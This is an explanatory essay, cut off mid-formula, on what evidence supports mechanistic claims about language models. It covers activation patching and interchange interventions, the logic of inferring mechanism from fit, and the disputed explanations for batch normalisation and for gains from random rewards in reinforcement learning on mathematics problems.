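# Does good performance show how a neural network works? Evidence for mechanistic claims about language models

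## What a mechanistic claim says and what evidence is offered for it

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on a large set of numbers, its weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the program does well at some task. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or fragment of a word. Because training sets the weights, and a large model has billions of them, its builders generally cannot say how it arrives at an answer. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out. Researchers in this field make mechanistic claims, which are statements that a model produces a behaviour by a particular mechanism. An example is the claim that one small component looks up which city a landmark is in.

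Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that anyone who has a network's weights can already account for every output, number by number. Researchers still lack a simpler description that a person can follow and that is still true of the network. *Causal Abstraction* compares this problem to the study of the mind, where what the vision scientist David Marr called the algorithmic level lies between the extremes of biochemistry and observable behaviour.

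A mechanistic claim must specify the algorithm a network follows and the parts of the network that carry it out. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) uses the example of a network that reads three whole numbers and outputs their sum. The network's behaviour is what it outputs for given inputs, such as 6 for 1, 2 and 3, and "the network adds" describes only this behaviour. An algorithm is a series of steps that would produce the behaviour. The network could add the first two numbers and then the third, but adding the last two first would give the same outputs, and so would looking up the sum in a table of every possible triple. The parts are the places in the network that carry out the steps. For example, a group of units in the second layer might hold the sum of the first two numbers.

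Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, also distinguish functional role from mechanism. "Children perform addition" describes a functional role but leaves open whether the child adds in her head or uses a calculator. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) takes a related distinction from the philosopher of science Carl Craver. A phenomenal model describes and predicts what a system does, while an explanatory model identifies the entities, activities and organisation that produce it.

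Any such claim also holds at some level of detail. Guest and Martin mention that modern processors predict which instructions a program will need next and execute them early, so the steps the chip performs differ from those in the programmer's code. The code is still a correct account of the program at its own level. Similarly, a mechanistic claim about a language model can be true without describing every multiplication, provided its author says which level it describes.

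### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Each list then passes through a stack of layers that each add to it, and the running total is called the residual stream.

Attention heads and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons) both add to the residual stream. Attention heads move information between positions, so a head at the last word can pick up something about a name ten words earlier. An MLP works on each position separately, with a linear step, a nonlinear step and another linear step. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, describe attention as a learnable pairwise multiplication that mixes the inputs, and the residual stream as the place where the contributions of attention and MLP add up and pass to the next layer.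 After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into logits, one score per possible next token. The model gives higher probability to tokens with higher logits.

An activation is any number, or list of numbers, that the network computes internally for a given input. Unlike weights, activations change from one input to the next. Every component adds its output to a common stream, so a researcher can overwrite one head's contribution without changing the others at that layer. Most experiments in this field rely on being able to do this.

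### Four kinds of evidence

The weakest evidence in common use is that a method improves performance. A researcher proposes a cause for networks learning badly, designs a technique to remove it, and finds that networks trained with the technique score higher. Often she also runs a retraining ablation, in which she leaves one component out of the design, trains again and compares the scores. The comparison can show that the component is useful, but it provides very little evidence about why, since a change to the training procedure alters many things at once and nobody has looked inside the trained network.

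Comparing outputs comes closer to testing a mechanistic claim. The researcher writes down an explicit algorithm, runs it on the same inputs as the network, and counts how often the two agree. A poor match can refute the claim that the network follows that algorithm exactly, but other algorithms with the same outputs remain possible even when the match is good, as the three ways of adding show.

In ablation, a researcher removes part of a trained network, or replaces its activation with an uninformative value, and measures what changes. The replacement may be zero, the part's average activation over a dataset, or its activation on an unrelated input. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports the objection that zeros and averages push a network too far from any state it could really reach, so some of the damage may come from the unusual replacement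 value. Researchers also use ablation to test a circuit, a subset of the network's parts and connections that they claim carries out a behaviour. They ablate everything outside the circuit and measure its faithfulness, which is how closely the remainder reproduces the full model's behaviour. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) notes that this test does not establish that the circuit is the smallest one that would suffice.

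State swaps are the strongest of the four because the researcher predicts a specific new answer, not just damage. The basic technique is activation patching, which means running a model on one input while replacing some activation with its value from another input. Heimersheim and Nanda explain it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the Louvre prompt and saves the internal activations. She then runs the Colosseum prompt, replaces the output of one MLP with the saved value, and compares the logits for "Rome" and "Paris". In an invented example, the logit of "Rome" minus that of "Paris" is +6 on the unpatched Colosseum prompt and −6 on the Louvre prompt. If patching the MLP in layer 5 lowers the difference to −3, that one swap produces 9 points of the 12-point change between the prompts. If patching the MLP in layer 9 leaves the difference at +5.8,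 that MLP contributes little to distinguishing the two landmarks.

Both prompts are in English and ask for a location, so parts of the model that process only the language or the type of answer hold nearly the same values in both runs, and swapping them has little or no effect. This makes patching precise but limits what it can find. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Swapping values between these prompts reveals the parts that distinguish the two people but misses any part that represents only that the answer is a country.

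#### Necessary and sufficient parts

Patching can run in either direction between a clean prompt, which has the desired answer, and a corrupted prompt, which does not. In noising, the researcher puts activations from the corrupted run into the clean run. If the model no longer gives the desired answer, those activations were necessary to maintain it. In denoising, the researcher puts clean activations into the corrupted run. If the desired answer returns, those activations were sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other.

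Suppose a part C fires only when A and B both fire. Noising either A or B breaks the behaviour, so noising finds both. Denoising A alone does nothing, because B is still corrupted. Now suppose C fires when either one does. Denoising A alone restores the behaviour, but noising A alone has no effect, because B still makes C fire. A researcher who ran only the noising experiment would wrongly conclude that A doesn't matter. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) therefore proposes running both directions and combining the results. The either-or case also occurs in real models, since some transformers contain backup heads that take over when another head is disabled. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup replaced about 0.7 of the lost contribution, so a head that contributed 10 points would appear to contribute only 3.

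A component can pass a sufficiency test even if it relies on earlier components. In a made-up circuit that Heimersheim and Nanda use, an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into "Prize". Restoring only the neuron's clean value brings back the right answer, but that value already depends on everything computed before it, so the result does not mean that the neuron produced the answer by itself.

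#### Scoring a whole algorithm

An interchange intervention uses the same kind of swap to test a complete algorithm. Suppose the claim about the network that sums x, y and z is that it first computes x + y and holds the result in a group of activations, H. The function that specifies which activations stand for which variables of the algorithm is called the alignment map. The researcher runs the network on a source input (4, 5, 7) and saves H, then runs it on a base input (1, 2, 3) with H overwritten by the saved value. If the claim is right, the network should add 9 from the source to 3 from the base and output 12.

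Rival accounts, meaning different mechanisms that would produce the same evidence, predict other outputs here. The output stays at 6 if H plays no part in the sum, and it becomes 9 if H holds only x, 13 if H holds y + z, and 16 if H already holds the whole sum. All five accounts give the same output on every ordinary input, so comparing outputs on those inputs could not have told them apart, however many were tested.

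Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. If 184 of 200 swaps give the predicted output, the accuracy is 92%. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), a score of 100% means the algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network, and a lower score means it is an approximate one. The score depends on which swaps are tested, and *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the underlying theory does not specify them. Geiger and colleagues describe the limiting case in which source and base are the same input. The swap then replaces a state with itself, so the accuracy measures only how often the network and the algorithm give the same output. A test set full of near-identical pairs would come close to this case, and its score would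 be higher than it should be.

Swapping a state also differs from reading it. To read a state, researchers often train a probe, a small classifier, to recover some quantity from a network's activations. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* points out that a probe can recover information from a state that plays no causal role in the network's behaviour.

### Why a good fit does not prove the mechanism

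Much of the reasoning from evidence of these kinds has a common form:

1. If the model used mechanism M, it would show behaviour B.
2. The model shows B.
3. So the model uses M.

Both premises can be true while the conclusion is false, because premise 1 does not rule out other ways of getting B. Logicians call this error affirming the consequent.

Guest and Martin criticise an argument they find in published claims about the brain, that an artificial network whose activity or behaviour correlates with human data must do what humans do. Researchers appear to start from the premise that if a model correlates with the data, it does what people do. The argument is valid, so Guest and Martin ask whether anyone believes this premise. Anyone who did would also have to accept that a model that doesn't do what people do doesn't correlate with the data. Image classifiers make bizarre mistakes on adversarial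 images, which are pictures altered in ways that people cannot see. Yet nobody concludes that those classifiers never correlated with human judgements on ordinary photographs; people conclude that the classifiers need more work. Researchers really accept the reverse premise, that if a model does what people do, it correlates with the data. From that premise and a correlation, nothing follows about whether the model does what people do.

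Their illustration is a pair of clocks that look identical and show the same time, though only one is digital. Someone who has seen inside only the digital clock, and infers from the matching faces that the other is digital too, has reasoned as in the three lines above and is wrong. Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023) retell the example in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, in answer to Steven Piantadosi's claim that language models refute Noam Chomsky's approach to language. They add an example from the philosopher Rosa Cao, in which two students pass an exam, one by understanding the material and one by cheating.

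BLiMP is a widely used test of whether a language model prefers grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. Kodner and colleagues examined its questions on subject-verb agreement, which are meant to show whether a model follows the structure of a sentence. In two thirds of them, the subject is right next to the verb. In the rest, another noun comes between them, as in "A niece of most senators hasn't descended most slopes", but the verb always agrees with the leftmost noun. A model could therefore get every question right by making the verb agree with the leftmost noun, without following the structure of the sentence. Kodner and colleagues don't claim that models do this, only that a perfect score wouldn't show whether they do.

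### What a good fit is worth

The best reply to this is that scientists constantly argue from fit and are often right. Guest and Martin grant that inference to the best explanation has the same logical form as affirming the consequent, and they recommend it so long as good explanations are available to choose from. An inference can be deductively invalid and still give a good reason for its conclusion. The strength of that reason depends on how probable the same fit would have been if the claim were false.

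Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, quote the philosopher Ronald Giere on the discovery of the structure of DNA. Watson and Crick's evidence was a pattern of spots on X-ray photographs. Scientists knew enough about X-rays and molecules to judge that this pattern would very likely appear if the model was right, and would be unlikely to appear if the real structure was quite different. The pattern supported the model mainly because of the second judgement, and claims about neural networks are often made without a judgement of that kind.

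Probability theory puts the two judgements into one formula:

odds on M after the evidence = odds on M before × (probability of the fit if M is true ÷ probability of the fit if M is false)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. The numbers in the following example are invented. A researcher suspects that a language model uses sentence structure to make verbs agree with their subjects. Before testing, she gives this a probability of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and gives the other 80% to shortcuts such as the leftmost-noun rule. The model's answers then match her account's predictions on 95% of the test sentences. This result could come from either of two tests. In the first, the sentences resemble those in BLiMP, where most shortcuts also succeed. In the second, she has chosen sentences like "According to the senators, the niece has left", where the leftmost noun is plural but the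 verb must be singular.

| | Sentences where shortcuts work | Sentences where shortcuts fail |
|---|---|---|
| Observed fit | 95% | 95% |
| Probability of such a fit if the claim is true | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Probability of such a fit if it is false | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.125 | 90 |
| Probability of the claim before the test | 20% | 20% |
| Probability of the claim after the test | 22% | 96% |

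The headline figure is the same in both columns, and a reader can learn almost nothing from it alone. A larger test of the first kind would not help much either, because a shortcut that works on a hundred such sentences will also work on ten thousand.

The probability of the fit if the claim is false is hard to estimate because it covers every rival account, including those nobody has thought of. Researchers can sometimes measure part of it. Kodner and colleagues cite an experiment on multiple-choice questions about pictures, where guessing among the four options would score 25%. Models that saw only the answer options, with neither picture nor question, scored 52.9%, against 65.7% for models that saw everything. Chance is the weakest rival available, and almost any account looks good against it, so a researcher who compared 65.7% only with guessing would credit the models with far more understanding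 of pictures than the result supports.

The same arithmetic explains the order of the four kinds of evidence. "x + y first" and "y + z first" predict the same outputs, so output matching gives a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 between them. The swap that should yield 12 does distinguish them, because the rival predicts 13. But internal evidence can still leave rivals. For one tiny network, an exhaustive search found thousands of explanations that pass the usual tests, and researchers have since proposed reporting rules meant to make such rivals visible.

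### Do hard tasks leave only one mechanism?

If a task were hard enough, good performance might be stronger evidence of how a system works than the clock example suggests. Many devices can tell the time, but perhaps few mechanisms can recognise any of a thousand kinds of object in a photograph. Under what Cao and Yamins call the contravariance principle, a harder task has a smaller set of solutions, so any two solutions are likely to be more alike. They define one task as harder than another if every system that solves the first also solves the second. They contrast sorting real photographs into 1,000 categories with the easier task of telling two simple shapes apart on a grey background.

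Cao and Yamins take their evidence from vision. After a linear fit, networks trained only to categorise photographs predicted the responses of neurons in several visual areas of the monkey brain better than earlier models had. Untrained networks, the wrong layers of the trained networks, and neurons from other brain areas all predicted those responses less well. Cao and Yamins argue that this predictive success would be a near miracle if the networks and the brain had nothing relevant in common.

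The definition guarantees less than the principle suggests. If every solution to the hard task also solves the easy one, the hard task has no more solutions than the easy one, but it may still have many, and they may differ widely. Cao and Yamins concede much of this. They call the principle a tautology and the strategy built on it a heuristic, do not claim that any task has a unique solution, and expect solutions to resemble each other only in "functionally relevant ways". BLiMP shows that a test can also look demanding to a linguist and still admit a one-line shortcut, so the effort a test takes people is a poor guide to how many mechanisms can pass it, which is what matters here.

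Yamins and Nayebi have since turned part of the principle into theorems. They call two networks weakly aligned at a layer if a linear map plus a constant shift converts one network's activations into the other's, and strongly aligned if the individual units match one to one, up to rescaling. Let d be the number of units in a layer, and m the smallest number of them that a network of that design can use and still solve the task. If two networks that solve the task are weakly aligned at that layer and the next, and the units in use meet some technical conditions, then at least a fraction m/d of the layer's units match one to one. With 1,000 units of which the task requires 700 (invented figures again), at least 70% would match. Another theorem shows that if two minimal networks, meaning networks with no redundant units, are weakly aligned at the final layer, they are also aligned at the earlier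 layers, except for a vanishingly small set of possible weights.

This is an advance on the informal argument, but its conditions are strict. Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether trained networks are minimal and whether training might steer them toward the exceptional weights, although they guess that m/d is "often not tiny" in practice. For transformers, the unit-by-unit result covers attention and MLPs but not the residual stream. Yamins and Nayebi also cite experiments on recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. In these experiments, harder tasks made the internal dynamics of separately trained networks more alike while their weights grew more different. Even if the theory succeeded completely, it would show that two networks share a mechanism without showing which mechanism it is. A researcher who had written down an algorithm with the right outputs would still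 have to find out whether the networks follow it.

The standing objection to any inference from performance to mechanism is multiple realisability. In the philosophy of mind, this is the thesis that different physical systems can realise the same mental state. More broadly, different mechanisms can carry out the same function, as the clocks illustrate. Some philosophers have concluded that the study of the mind can ignore the brain. McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, reject that inference with the example of chess. People play it with carved pieces, with coconuts in the sand or on a screen, so no physical property makes something a pawn. Yet an observer trying to work out the rules by watching would learn a good deal from noticing that the eight pieces in the front row have the same size and shape. An interpretability researcher is in a similar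 position, but can also intervene on the network's components.

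## Training methods that work for a different reason: batch normalisation and random rewards

Batch normalisation and reinforcement learning on mathematics problems both raise scores, and each came with an explanation of why it works. Researchers later removed the supposed cause of each improvement and found that much of the improvement remained.

A retraining ablation trains a network without some component X to test whether networks of that design do better with it. Removing X from a trained network tests whether that network, with its present weights, depends on X. The two experiments can give different results. Suppose an image classifier trained with X labels 92% of images correctly. A network trained without X might also reach 92%, even though removing X from the first network reduces its accuracy to chance, because its other parts adjusted to X during training. Or X might stabilise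 the early stages of training but do so little by the end that removing it then doesn't reduce accuracy. To test why a component helps, a researcher has to leave it in place and change the factor thought to explain the benefit.

### Batch normalisation and internal covariate shift

Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced batch normalisation in 2015. A network trains on small batches of examples and adjusts its weights slightly after each batch. Batch normalisation takes each unit's activations across the batch, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. If a unit's activations on four images are 2, 4, 6 and 8, the mean is 5 and the standard deviation about 2.24, so they become −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The network then multiplies the results by one learned number and adds another, so training can still change their scale and mean.

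Ioffe and Szegedy wanted to reduce what they called internal covariate shift. A layer in the middle of a network receives its inputs from earlier layers. Every training step changes the weights of those layers, so the distribution of the middle layer's inputs changes too, even if the images fed to the network don't. On this account, training is slow because each layer has to keep adapting to these changes, and batch normalisation helps by holding the mean and variance of the inputs steady.

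The method worked very well, and most deep learning models soon used it. But Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, found little concrete evidence for the explanation. They trained a standard image classifier with and without batch normalisation. The normalised network trained much faster and scored higher, but the inputs to its layers were only marginally more stable.

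They then made each layer's inputs unstable again by adding random noise to every activation after each normalisation layer. The noise came from a distribution whose mean and variance changed at every training step, so the inputs to the next layer shifted more than in a network with no normalisation. If batch normalisation helps by keeping those inputs stable, the noise should have destroyed the benefit. But the noisy network trained almost as well as the ordinary normalised one, and much better than the one without normalisation.

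The same amount of noise stopped the plain network from training at all, so shifting inputs can do harm. One likely reason the batch-normalised network still trained is that each normalisation layer removes much of the disturbance from earlier layers before the experimenters add more. The experiment refutes the claim that batch normalisation helps by making layer inputs stable, but it does not refute the idea that instability is bad for training.

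Because the mean and variance of the inputs might be the wrong measure of the shift, Santurkar and colleagues also tried one closer to the training process. Training adjusts each layer along a gradient, the direction in weight space that changes the error fastest. They compared a layer's gradient before the earlier layers update, G, with its gradient afterwards, G′. The distance ‖G − G′‖ measures how much the earlier layers' updates change the adjustment this layer needs. Batch normalisation often increased this distance. In a 25-layer network without nonlinear steps, G and G′ were nearly the same without normalisation and almost uncorrelated with it, yet the normalised network again performed far better.

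#### The smoother-loss account

Santurkar and colleagues proposed that batch normalisation makes the loss surface smoother. The loss is the error that training is meant to reduce, and its surface shows how that error varies with the network's weights. On a rugged surface, the slope, or gradient, at one point is a poor guide to the slope nearby, so training must take small steps. The researchers found that the gradient changed far less along the direction of a step in normalised networks, by close to a factor of 100 early in training. They also proved that, under certain conditions, adding a normalisation layer makes the loss and its gradient change more slowly. Three other ways of normalising activations smoothed the loss and improved performance to a similar degree, even though they made layer inputs less stable than in a plain network.

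The smoothness explanation has drawn more criticism than the evidence against the original one. In *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization*, Kohler, Daneshmand and colleagues (2018) accepted the noise experiment as strong evidence against the original explanation, but objected that smoothing can at best speed up training by a constant factor and cannot change how the remaining error shrinks with the number of steps. The smoothness analysis also covers only the most sharply curved direction of the landscape at each point, and holds fixed the two numbers per unit that a real network learns.

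Kohler and colleagues argue instead that batch normalisation helps because it lets training optimise the length and direction of a unit's weight vector separately. They prove that this speeds up convergence on some simple problems, mostly with normally distributed inputs, but it is unclear whether it explains the success of large networks. The case for smoothness is also incomplete. Santurkar and colleagues measured smoothness alongside better training, but did not test whether training would still improve if they kept the normalisation and made the loss rugged again. These gaps gave engineers no reason to stop using batch normalisation. Likewise, a method for editing facts in a language model can be useful even if its inventors are wrong about where the facts are stored.

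### Rewarding a language model at random

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is a way of training language models on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several answers to a problem, and the program compares each final result with the correct one and gives a reward of 1 or 0. An algorithm called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) then scores each answer against the others in its group, as Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, set out:

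advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If one answer in four is right, the right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong answer has about −0.58. GRPO changes the weights to make every token of the right answer more probable and the tokens of the wrong answers less probable, then repeats this with a new problem. Models trained this way score much higher on mathematics tests. The natural explanation is that the model learns to reason better from the checker's feedback on which reasoning led to correct answers.

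Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, replaced the checker with progressively worse ones. They mainly studied Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small Alibaba model that many researchers used for such experiments. Before training, it solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
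| The answer the untrained model gave most often | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing: a coin toss for each answer | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

The coin-toss rewards carried no information about which answers were correct, yet the model gained almost three quarters as much as it did with a working checker. Even if most of the rewarded answers were right, that would not explain the gain, because most of the penalised answers would be right too, and GRPO subtracts the group's average reward.

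Llama and OLMo2 models, from Meta and the Allen Institute for AI, gained little from these spurious rewards or got worse. Many proposals for training with weak rewards had relied mainly on gains in Qwen models as evidence. Shao and colleagues retested two of them, one that rewards agreement with the model's own majority answer and one that trains on a single problem. Both improved Qwen models but often failed to improve others.

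### Three explanations of the gain

#### Clipping and existing behaviour

Shao and colleagues noticed that Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although nothing ran the code and the model wrote the supposed output itself. Its answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, much more often than its answers without code. After training with spurious rewards, the share of answers with code rose above 90%. On average across the reward types, problems on which the model switched from words to code accounted for 58.3% of its gain in accuracy.

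They also intervened on this behaviour by forcing each answer to begin with a sentence about using Python. This raised the model's score by 15 points with no training, but lowered a Llama model's score by 21.6. When they rewarded boxed answers only if the answers contained no Python, the gain from that reward disappeared. Under the same restriction, the gain from rewarding wrong answers remained on MATH-500 but shrank on harder tests. More frequent use of code therefore explains only part of the gains.

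Shao and colleagues attribute random rewards' ability to favour one behaviour over another to clipping. GRPO stops pushing a token's probability further in one direction once it has moved that way by more than a set proportion, commonly 20%. Without that limit, random pushes up and down would cancel on average. With it, a token above its upper limit gets only downward pushes, and a token below its lower limit gets only upward ones. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a token with a probability of 0.85. Its upper limit would be 1.02, which is impossible to reach, so only the upward bias at the lower limit can affect it. Tokens that were already likely therefore tend to become likelier.

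Shao and colleagues found no reliable gain when they trained with random rewards and no clipping, although individual runs varied so much that some improved by chance. In 2025 they left the exact mechanism to future work, but in the abstract of their February 2026 revision they attributed the gains from random rewards to clipping and wrote that these gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

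Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found instead that across repeated runs Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved with clipping switched off and sometimes declined with it on. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the rest of the training signal was at least 17 times as large. But that calculation compares average sizes, and a small effect that is always in the same direction can outweigh larger ones that cancel out. The runs without clipping are stronger evidence that the gain doesn't depend on it.

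#### Contamination

Wu and colleagues suspected that the model had been trained on the test problems. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked it to continue. It reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B, and correctly answered 53.6% of these unfinished problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, neither model reproduced the rest of any problem. This is very strong evidence that MATH-500 was in Qwen's training data. On this explanation, random rewards made the model more likely to retrieve answers it had already memorised.

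To test the memorisation explanation, Wu and colleagues generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, such as long chains of fractions and squares. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems. Random rewards gave unstable results and no reliable improvement, and rewarding only wrong answers made performance collapse. The comparison with MATH-500 is imperfect because the new problems require a different skill and used a different reward. Exact answers with many decimal places were so rare that the experimenters gave partial credit for close ones. The failure of random rewards here fits memorisation, but it would also fit the explanation that random rewards help only with problems the model already tends to get right.

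A training method can also appear to teach a model something when it has only made up for a testing setup that lowered the model's starting score. Wu and colleagues found that the standard chat format considerably lowered the untrained model's accuracy, and that much of the apparent gain from training only brought it back to what it could do without the format. In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao's team reported that an irrelevant prompt alone gave a 19.4% improvement on MATH-500 over Qwen's default prompt.

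#### The strength of the model

Chen and colleagues argue that random rewards do less harm to a model that is usually right. If a model writes G answers and n of them are correct, replacing a perfect checker with coin-toss rewards reduces the total advantage given to the correct answers by n(G − n)/G on average. With 16 answers, the loss is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. The formula is symmetric around the halfway point, so stronger models lose less only once they get more than half their answers right. It describes how much useful signal random rewards destroy, but doesn't explain where the improvement comes from.

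Their experiments give the idea some support. A Llama model that had learned from the outputs of a stronger reasoning model gained about as much from random rewards as Qwen2.5-Math-7B did, while the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not. When they trained the models on harder problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B stopped improving, but two stronger models still improved.

Chen and colleagues conclude that contamination cannot account for the gains. The result for the small Qwen model, which had probably seen the test too, suggests that contamination isn't enough by itself, although Shao and colleagues had found slow gains in the same model. The Llama result is less helpful than it looks, because Chen and colleagues report signs of contamination on MATH-500 in both the base version of that model and the model it learned from. We would therefore also expect it to gain if contamination were the cause.

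### Attempts to separate the explanations

Two studies from 2026 tried to distinguish these accounts more directly. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured perplexity, which is lower when a model gives a text more probability. As Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on wrong answers, the perplexity of MATH-500 answers fell, while the perplexity of the problems and answers together rose. Llama did not show this split, and answers to the uncontaminated LiveMathBench stayed improbable. These results would be expected if training strengthened the retrieval of stored answers while making the model worse at language in general.

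They then copied activations from the trained model into the original one, layer by layer, and checked whether the original gave the right answers. Copying MLP activations restored more accuracy than copying attention heads, and the effect dropped sharply after layer 20. Scaling selected MLP units up or down in the trained model raised or lowered its performance on contaminated problems. These interventions act on a finished network, so they can show what it relies on, which comparing training runs cannot do.

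They are weaker evidence that it relies on memory. Yan and colleagues counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. Any mechanism behind the improvement, whether or not it involved memorisation, would distinguish those questions from the rest. The evidence for memorisation comes mainly from the contamination tests and the perplexity results. The location is also uncertain, because copying activations from earlier layers worked well too.

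Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, generated new arithmetic word problems to avoid leaked answers. They used two checkpoints (saved versions) of OLMo-2, whose developers publish checkpoints from throughout its training. The first came from the end of pre-training, which used mostly web text, and the second from slightly later, after a small amount of training on more selective data, known as mid-training. Each checkpoint generated a set of answers. The researchers then trained each checkpoint on both sets with identical random rewards, running each combination 16 times.

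| Source of the answers | Checkpoint trained on them | Score before | Mean gain | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pre-training | End of pre-training | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| End of pre-training | Early mid-training | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Early mid-training | End of pre-training | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Early mid-training | Early mid-training | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

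Since the problems were new, the model cannot have been retrieving their answers. The number of correct answers that happened to earn a reward was the same for both checkpoints being trained, so the loss that Chen and colleagues calculate cannot explain why one learned more. The difference must lie in the checkpoints themselves. Mao and colleagues suggest that the later checkpoint already had abilities it did not use reliably, and that training with random rewards sometimes made them easier to use.

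Mao and colleagues also found that the prompt matters. They trained a later checkpoint on meaningless strings of tokens instead of problems. When each string came after an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best run's score on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run scored above 23%. They do not identify the exact mechanism, and say the model may only have learned to produce its answers more reliably.

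OLMo-2 gained little from random rewards in the original experiments but later improved on new problems, so it would be wrong to sort whole model families into those that respond and those that don't. There is also no strong reason to expect one explanation for every case, because memorised answers probably explain much of Qwen's gain on MATH-500 but cannot explain OLMo-2's gain on new problems.

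### When correct rewards make the difference

A working checker can still improve performance far more than random rewards do. At the end of pre-training, the OLMo-2 checkpoint that Mao and colleagues studied gained 79.5 points on average with correct rewards and 4.3 with random ones. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the mean effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points at only three. The largest gain came at the early mid-training checkpoint, where four of the eight runs produced nearly all of it.

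Qwen2.5-Math-7B shows a similar contrast on AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition whose questions postdate the model's training data. Shao and colleagues found that correct rewards did clearly better than the other rewards, which changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Correct rewards also had a different effect on the model's use of code, which became more frequent at first and then less frequent as the model got better at solving problems in words.

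Gupta and Joshi also describe an experiment that gradually removed the information from the rewards by flipping them for a certain share of questions, so that right answers earned 0 and wrong ones 1. With no flips, the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.82% to 75.85% on MATH-500. With 40% flipped, it still reached 72.02%, because a reward was more likely to go to a right answer than to a wrong one. With 50% flipped, the rewards carried no information about correctness and the model did not learn. A noisy checker can therefore be nearly as good as a perfect one, but this model needed some information about which answers were right.

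### Removing the supposed cause

Adding noise after batch normalisation and rewarding answers by coin toss instead of with a checker are the same kind of control. The experimenters kept the method, removed what its designers said made it work, and checked whether the improvement remained. This measures how probable the improvement would be if the explanation were false, which is one of the things an ordinary comparison of scores leaves unknown. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a gain of more than 20 points is quite likely without any information about correctness, so a gain of 29 is poor evidence that the model learned from being told which answers were right. For OLMo-2 at the end of pre-training, a gain of 79.5 points is very good evidence that it did.

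Qwen's 29.1-point gain can be split into 21.4 points unrelated to correctness and 7.7 points due to it only if correct rewards did everything that random rewards do and then added something. Code use changed differently under the two kinds of reward, which suggests that the model reached similar scores partly in different ways.

If removing the supposed cause also removes the improvement, the cause was needed in that setting, but how it works remains open. For example, correct rewards might build a new procedure for arithmetic or make an existing one more reliable, and either would produce the scores that Mao and colleagues report. The conclusion also depends on removing nothing but the supposed cause and repeating the runs enough times to tell an effect from luck. In the 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues recommend testing random or otherwise uninformative rewards as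 a standard baseline on several families of models.

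## Outputs that match an algorithm: in-context learning and gradient descent

Language models can also get better at a task from examples in the prompt, without further training. Researchers call this in-context learning. If a prompt contains a few film reviews, each labelled positive or negative, followed by an unlabelled one, a large model will label the last review correctly more often than it would without the examples. The model's weights don't change, so any information from the examples exists only in its activations.

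Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes the weights in small steps along the gradient to reduce the error. The learning rate, η, sets the length of each step. In 2022, three groups proposed that in-context learning works in much the same way, with a transformer's layers carrying out steps of gradient descent as it processes the examples.

Three claims about transformers and gradient descent are easy to confuse. The first is that some setting of a transformer's weights would make it implement gradient descent. The second is that a transformer trained specially on a suitable task does implement it. The third is that an ordinary language model, trained only to predict text, does too. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024) argue that results about hand-built and specially trained transformers offer little support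 for the third claim.

### One attention layer as one gradient step

The simplest case is linear regression. Each example pairs a list of numbers, x_i, with an answer, y_i = w · x_i, where w is a hidden list of weights and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Given N examples and a new input q, the task is to predict w · q. Gradient descent reduces the average squared error,

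L(w) = (1/2N) Σ (w · x_i − y_i)²

and one step changes the weights to

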